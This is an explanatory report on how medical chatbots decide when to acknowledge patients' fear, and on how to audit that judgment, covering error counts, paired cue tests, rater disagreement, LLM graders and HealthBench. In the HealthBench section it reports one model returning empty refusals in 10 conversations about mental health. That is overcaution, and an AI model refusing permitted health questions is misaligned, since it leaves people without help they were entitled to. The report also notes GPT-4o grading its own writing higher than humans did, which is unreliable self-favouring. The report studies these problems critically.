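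### The limits of written rules

A clinic that builds its own chatbot on Claude doesn't get these instructions automatically. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that updates to them do not apply to the API, the service other companies use to access the models. The clinic has to write its own rules, and it may have to solve problems that Anthropic has addressed in its own app. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic reported that two new models had become worse in some ways at replying to users who discussed suicide and self-harm. It largely dealt with this, along with some child-safety problems, by updating the prompt for claude.ai.

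That case also shows the main advantage of written instructions: a developer can change them without retraining the model. But a change that fixes one problem may cause another. OpenAI changed the prompt for GPT-5.2 Instant in January 2026 to make it more conversational, then updated the model in February to make its tone more measured. In March it introduced GPT-5.3 Instant, partly to stop the unwarranted assumptions about emotion. The release notes don't show that the January change caused the later complaints, but the sequence suggests that finding the right tone by adjusting general instructions is hard.

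Anyone can read the published rules, but they are incomplete. Anthropic publishes one version of each current prompt, a version it uses in some chats with web search turned off. The software developer Simon Willison noted in September 2026 that the published text left out other blocks of instructions, including those for memory and web search.

A model also may not follow its written rules. OpenAI acknowledges in the *Model Spec* that its models do not yet fully reflect it. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow their developers' guidelines, describes expressing empathy as one of the more subjective traits in OpenAI's document. A rule about when to express empathy is much harder to check than a rule against giving a dose from memory.

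### Training on example replies

Training can build the judgment into the model, so it doesn't depend on a long list of instructions. But the model will learn whatever pattern the examples contain. If it learns from real doctors' replies, it may learn to ignore the patient's fear, as the iCliniq doctor did. If every example is warm, it may learn to be warm to everyone, and such training has also made some models less accurate.

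The examples therefore need to include messages from frightened patients, with replies that acknowledge the fear, and plain messages, with replies that only inform. Matched pairs would be especially useful. For instance, the patient with the headache could send two versions of the same message, only one of which mentions being scared of a brain tumour. Both replies would give the same explanation of why sinusitis is more likely, but the reply to the frightened version would acknowledge the fear first. This should teach the model to change only the opening of its reply when a patient is afraid, although developers would still need to check that it learned this.

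OpenAI's work on mental health conversations suggests that training can improve how a model responds to distress. More than 170 mental health experts helped the company improve how ChatGPT recognises distress and guides people towards support. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) reports 65 to 80% fewer replies that fell short of the company's standards. This result concerns sensitive conversations, so it doesn't show whether the model also became more likely to offer sympathy to someone asking about Tylenol.

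Training is the hardest of the three methods to inspect. When a trained model acknowledges emotions unnecessarily, the developer has no label or instruction to correct. The developer can only add or change training examples, retrain the model, and see whether the replies improve.

Written criteria need little data, so they are the best starting point for most medical developers. It is still useful to have the model label the message in a separate step before it replies. This lets the developer see whether a bad reply came from poor judgment or poor wording, and later replace the labelling step with a trained classifier.

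### When a clinician approves the reply

Randhawa and colleagues want developers to use the EAF only where clinicians keep final authority over how and when a reply expresses empathy. They also want the system to give clinicians "transparent rationales" for its suggestions. For example, the software might show a doctor a draft reply with the note "Emotional reaction suggested: the patient writes that they are scared of a brain tumour." The doctor could keep, rewrite or delete the acknowledgment.

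Their own RoBERTa classifiers couldn't produce that note because they give only yes or no. GPT-4o named the cues it found, but it often mistook physical discomfort for emotional distress. A clinic could use a classifier to label the message and a language model to point to the relevant words, as long as the doctor checks those words against the message.

Giving clinicians the final say carries some risk, because a doctor who doesn't respond to patients' emotional cues in person may also delete a fitting acknowledgment from a draft. But the doctor may know the patient's history, which no classifier could learn from the message. The suggestion is most useful as a reminder to a doctor who would otherwise consider only the symptoms.

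Approval also protects patients only if the doctor reads the draft carefully. If the drafts are like ChatGPT's replies in 2025, which all contained some compassion, the doctor will need to delete sympathy more often than add it. A busy doctor may leave a harmless-looking "I'm sorry to hear that" in every message.

### When the chatbot answers alone

Chatbots now give too many health answers for clinicians to approve most of them. According to OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), more than 40 million people ask ChatGPT healthcare questions every day. A wrong label or a clumsy sentence goes into the replies they read without a clinician correcting it first.

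This is a reason to choose wording that does little harm if the judgment is wrong. A doctor who knows the patient can approve "You've been dreading this result" in a draft, but a chatbot replying on its own should say this only to patients who have said they were dreading it.

A chatbot working alone also can't phone a patient or arrange an urgent appointment, so when a message suggests danger, the reply has to direct the person to someone who can help. Anthropic asks Claude to respond with "care and compassion" to people who have suicidal thoughts, and to point them towards helplines, professionals, or trusted friends and family.

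The one advantage of answering alone is speed. A patient may wait a day for a dry reply from a clinic, but someone who gets one from a chatbot can write back at once to say they are frightened. If the chatbot judges the new message together with the earlier ones, it can then make up for the missed acknowledgment, though this doesn't help patients who leave after reading the dry reply.

Clinicians can still supervise a chatbot that answers on its own by writing its criteria and regularly reading a sample of its conversations. Separate labels make this much easier because a reviewer can pull out the messages marked as needing only information and check whether any came from patients who were afraid.

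## Testing whether a chatbot judges well

When clinicians score a sample of a chatbot's conversations, an average empathy score can't show whether the chatbot judges well, because a chatbot that acknowledges feelings in every reply can score highly. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), for example, physicians rate responses to emotion from "very poor" to "excellent". The criteria include acknowledging emotions and expressing sympathy, but none covers sympathy that the patient didn't need.

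Some scales penalise stock phrases. *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026) gives low marks for generic empathy. The grading instructions in *DischargeSim* penalise "overuse of generic reassurances" but reserve the highest marks for replies that are "highly empathetic". A plain answer to a calm patient can't earn those marks, even if it is what the patient needed.

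### Counting both errors

A better test counts missed and unneeded acknowledgments separately. Suppose a clinic audits 1,000 messages, and raters decide that 300 of them call for acknowledgment. The figures here are invented:

| | Chatbot acknowledged | Chatbot only informed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message called for acknowledgment | 280 | 20 | 300 |
| Information was enough | 350 | 350 | 700 |
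| Total | 630 | 370 | 1,000 |

The chatbot missed 20 of the 300 messages that called for acknowledgment, or 7%. It added unneeded acknowledgment to 350 of the other 700, or 50%. Only 280 of its 630 acknowledgments (44%) were called for.

Suppose a grader gives 4 out of 5 for empathy to every reply with an acknowledgment and 2 to every reply without one. This chatbot would average 3.3. A chatbot that judged all 1,000 messages correctly would average 2.6, and one that acknowledged feelings every time would average 4, so the average would rank the three in the wrong order.

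The two error rates can also be used to compare chatbots that fail in different ways. If a second chatbot acknowledged emotions less often, missing 60 needed acknowledgments and adding 70 unneeded ones, it would have 40 more misses than the first chatbot but 280 fewer unneeded acknowledgments. The first would be better only if a missed acknowledgment did more than seven times as much harm as an unneeded one.

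The 44% figure depends on the share of messages that call for acknowledgment. If 600 of the 1,000 messages had called for acknowledgment and the chatbot had made errors at the same rates, 74% of its acknowledgments would have been called for. Clinics with different patients should therefore compare the two error rates rather than this figure.

The audit also needs enough messages that call for acknowledgment. With 300, sampling error alone means the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 10%. An audit of 100 messages would include only about 30 that call for acknowledgment, so two extra misses would raise the miss rate by seven percentage points. Raters should label each message before they see the reply, because a kind reply could persuade them that the patient had needed kindness.

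### Changing one cue at a time

An audit shows how often a chatbot is wrong, but not which part of the message led it astray. A paired test can show this by keeping the medical question fixed and adding or removing one cue. For example, a tester could start with "I take lisinopril for blood pressure and have had a dry cough for three weeks. Could the tablets be causing it?" A dry cough is a common side effect of lisinopril. The tester then adds one sentence at a time:

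| Added sentence | Acknowledgment | Medical answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | The tablets may be the cause; ask the prescriber about alternatives before stopping |
| "I'm scared it's lung cancer." | Recognises the fear | Same advice, with an explanation of how likely cancer is |
| "I'm so tired from coughing all night that I snap at my children." | Recognises the strain at home | Same advice, perhaps with help for the nights |
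| "I also take vitamin D." | None | Same advice |
| "I've started coughing up blood." | Optional | Different advice, because this needs urgent assessment |

The sentence about vitamin D tests whether the chatbot is reacting to length or medical detail. The one about blood tests whether the chatbot still changes its advice when the medical facts change. "My father died of lung cancer" would be a poor choice for this test because it is both a possible sign of fear and medical history, so a change in the advice would be hard to interpret.

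Emotional wording can alter a model's advice, so testers should check that two messages differing only in emotion get the same likely cause, urgency and recommended treatment. A clinician could compare the two replies with the acknowledgments removed, so that a kinder opening doesn't influence the comparison. Testers should also send each message several times, because the chatbot's replies may vary.

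When only one message in a pair calls for acknowledgment, the pair should count as correct only if both replies are right. A chatbot that always acknowledges feelings would then score zero, as would one that never does. The chatbot in the invented audit would get about 47% of such pairs right (0.93 × 0.50) if its errors on the two messages were independent.

Edited messages are somewhat artificial, because a frightened person may write the whole message differently. A chatbot could pass these tests by reacting to the word "scared" and still miss fear that a real patient only hints at. The pairs should therefore include messages that only hint at fear, but even then they can't replace an audit of real messages.

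### Keeping disagreement in the labels

Both tests need labels, but readers often disagree about whether a message calls for acknowledgment, as the two people who applied the EAF did. It is better to keep every reader's rating than to force one label on each message.

If seven of ten raters think a message calls for acknowledgment, an informational answer could count as 0.7 of a missed acknowledgment, and an answer that acknowledges the patient's emotions could count as 0.3 of an unneeded one. The clinic could then report results for clear and contested messages separately, and apply its chosen threshold for doubtful cases.

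Two raters are too few to show whether readers in general are evenly divided about a message. Even if 90% of readers would give the same yes-or-no answer, two raters chosen at random would disagree 18% of the time.

Physicians also disagree when they judge medical chatbots. HealthBench, a test of medical chatbots that OpenAI released in 2025, includes physicians' judgments of whether replies met written criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgments and found that physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. About 94% of the cases had only two graders, so most disagreements were ties. The paper recommends keeping the full spread of physicians' judgments, to distinguish a model that is wrong from one that agrees with a minority of physicians.

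They also found that physicians disagreed in 28% of cases when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, but in 13% when the medicine itself was uncertain, the same rate as when there was no uncertainty. Missing context explained only a small part of the overall disagreement, but testers can reduce that part. Raters should therefore see the whole conversation, including any earlier message in which the patient said they were frightened.

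The raters should include patients, who know what it is like to receive such a reply, and clinicians, who are better at recognising a serious symptom. Averaging the two groups' ratings could hide a useful difference. If most patients want acknowledgment for a type of message and most clinicians don't, the clinic needs to know that before it chooses a default.

Patients may be less reliable at judging the replies if they resemble the untrained online workers that Kumar and colleagues studied. The workers gave higher ratings than experts on 18 of 21 measures. In 48% of the conversations where the experts thought a reply dismissed the person's emotions, at least one worker thought it validated those emotions or showed understanding. One such reply began, "Yea, we all wish things were different".

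### Language models as graders

People can't read every reply from a busy chatbot, so developers often use a language model to grade the replies. The most direct evidence on how well this works for empathy is a study by Kumar and colleagues, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026. It used 200 conversations, 50 from each of four datasets, in which one person described a personal problem and another tried to help. Three communication experts, who also co-wrote the study, each made 1,050 ratings, answering 21 questions such as how far a reply validated the person's emotions.

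Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated the same replies. Each model received an explanation of empathic communication and three examples with experts' scores. The main results are for Gemini. Measured by a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, its median agreement with the experts was 0.60, compared with 0.58 between experts and 0.33 between the online workers and the experts.

This comparison slightly favours Gemini, because the researchers compared it with the median of the three experts' ratings, which is steadier than any one expert's. Its agreement also varied a great deal from one question to another:

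| What they rated | Experts with each other | Gemini with the experts | Online workers with the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reaction | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Interpretation | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Practical advice | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Dismissing the person's emotions | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

Gemini was therefore reasonably good at judging whether a reply acknowledged the person's feelings, but poor at judging whether it dismissed them. Such a grader could easily pass a medical chatbot that tells a terrified patient not to worry. Human reviewers should check for dismissive replies until a newer model is shown to do better.

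The conversations were all about personal troubles, and none of the 21 questions covered whether the person needed empathy. The study therefore supports using a model to check what a reply contains, but not to decide what kind of reply a message needs. In an audit, people should label the messages, and a model can then check the replies.

Models can also favour their own writing. In *The Biased Oracle* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 graded the empathy of speeches that the two models had written for patients. GPT-4o marked its own speeches significantly higher than human raters did, while Claude's marks for those speeches were close to the human ones. The two models agreed poorly about which speeches were most empathic, and both models' marks were further from the human average when the human raters disagreed with each other.

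Graders do better at ranking chatbots when they answer many narrow questions. In *HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash checked the replies of 20 models against specific criteria. The three graders ranked the models almost identically, although Gemini was more lenient. Averaging over 610 conversations also helped, because errors on single replies partly cancel out. A clinic comparing chatbots should therefore use the same grader for all of them, and ask it something like "Does the reply recognise that the patient is scared of a brain tumour?" instead of "How empathic is this reply?"

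### What HealthBench tests

Developers often report HealthBench scores for new models, so it matters whether the benchmark covers this judgment. It contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, written by 262 physicians, with a median of 11 criteria per conversation according to *ClinConsensus* (2026). Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. A grading model marks which criteria the reply meets, and the score is the sum of their points divided by the total positive points available.

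According to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a public version of the test, 39% of the criteria concern completeness, 33% accuracy, 16% context awareness, 8% communication quality and 4% following instructions. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) does not mention feelings in its descriptions of communication quality and context awareness, the two categories where emotion might seem to belong. It describes communication quality as clear, well-structured writing at the right technical level. Context awareness covers things like the user's role, region and earlier messages, and whether the model asks for missing details.

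Individual HealthBench criteria could still reward or penalise emotional language, since physicians wrote them for particular conversations. The criteria are public, so a developer could search them for words such as "empathy" and "reassurance" and count the points attached to the matching criteria. Without such a count, a high HealthBench score is not evidence that a model acknowledges patients' emotions when it should.

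An example from Inspect Evals shows how a reply could get a perfect total score without acknowledging the patient's emotions. A woman with diabetes writes that she is "scared of needles" and worried about low blood sugar. The reply explains that modern insulin pens have very fine needles, which earns all six points for addressing her concerns about needles, but it never acknowledges that she is scared. The example was probably made up to explain the scoring, since its categories don't match HealthBench's own, but the real test calculates scores the same way.

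Unneeded sympathy may also lose a chatbot few points on HealthBench. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classifies 76.1% of the benchmark's criteria as checking that something is present and 22.5% as checking that something is absent. An extra sentence of sympathy loses points only if one of the criteria for that conversation counts against it.

Emergencies are a partial exception. Ravichandran and colleagues quote one criterion that gives 10 points if the reply tells the user, within its first one or two sentences, to call for help. A reply that opened with a paragraph of sympathy would lose those points.

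HealthBench's successors don't score acknowledgment separately either. Flathers and colleagues selected 610 HealthBench conversations relevant to mental health, including 84 about anxiety and 19 about suicide or self-harm. More of these patients are probably distressed, but the grading criteria are unchanged, so the scores still mix acknowledgment with everything else. The top five models were statistically tied at 0.61 to 0.63. Claude Opus 5 also returned empty refusals in 10 of the conversations. An audit of acknowledgment should count these refusals separately from informational answers.

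OpenAI's HealthBench Professional tests clinical tasks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, so it is even less relevant to how a chatbot answers a frightened patient. A developer who wants to test this judgment has to add their own audit or paired tests.

### Whether some patients get more empathy

Paired tests can also vary the patient's characteristics. Yao and colleagues wrote 156 prompts asking GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 to tell a patient about a diagnosis, varying the patient's age, gender, education, geographical group and illness. The two models then graded the responses from 1 to 3. Scores for understanding the patient stayed high throughout, but scores for warmth varied.

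The models were less warm toward patients with a medical degree than toward those with a high school education or less. This is hard to justify, because a doctor with pancreatic cancer may be just as frightened as anyone else. The models also used simpler language for patients with less education, which makes more sense. Part of the gap in warmth may come from children, because the researchers always gave them the lowest education level and GPT-4o gave higher marks to speeches for children.

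Warmth also differed by illness. Speeches about Alzheimer's disease scored highest and those about chronic heart disease scored lowest, even below those about obesity. This is hard to interpret because the obesity prompts included children aged 8 and 12.

The two models' ratings did not differ significantly by gender or geographical group. But when four members of the research team rated some of GPT-4o's speeches, they found significantly less warmth in those for African women than in those for European women, a difference that neither model's ratings showed. The difference is weak evidence of bias, because it rests on about ten speeches per group and is one of several comparisons, but it is still a good reason not to rely only on models to check for unequal treatment.

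*Are LLMs Empathetic to All?* (2025) reports larger differences. The researchers gave models from four families descriptions of the same emotional experiences while changing the user's age, gender and culture, and found that empathy varied substantially. The descriptions weren't medical messages, which may explain some of the difference from Yao's results.

Neither study shows whether a chatbot misses more acknowledgments for some groups, because neither separates people who needed acknowledgment from people who didn't. A chatbot could acknowledge feelings equally often in two groups and still miss more of the messages that call for it in one of them. Suppose each group sends 100 messages, half of which call for acknowledgment, and the chatbot acknowledges feelings in 50 replies to each group. If 45 of those replies answer messages that called for acknowledgment in the first group, but only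 30 do in the second, the miss rate is 10% in the first group and 40% in the second.

An audit should therefore report both error rates for each group and include enough messages from smaller groups to measure them. The raters should include people from those groups. If raters overlook the way some patients express distress, they will label those patients' messages as needing only information, and when the chatbot also misses the distress, its reply will count as correct.
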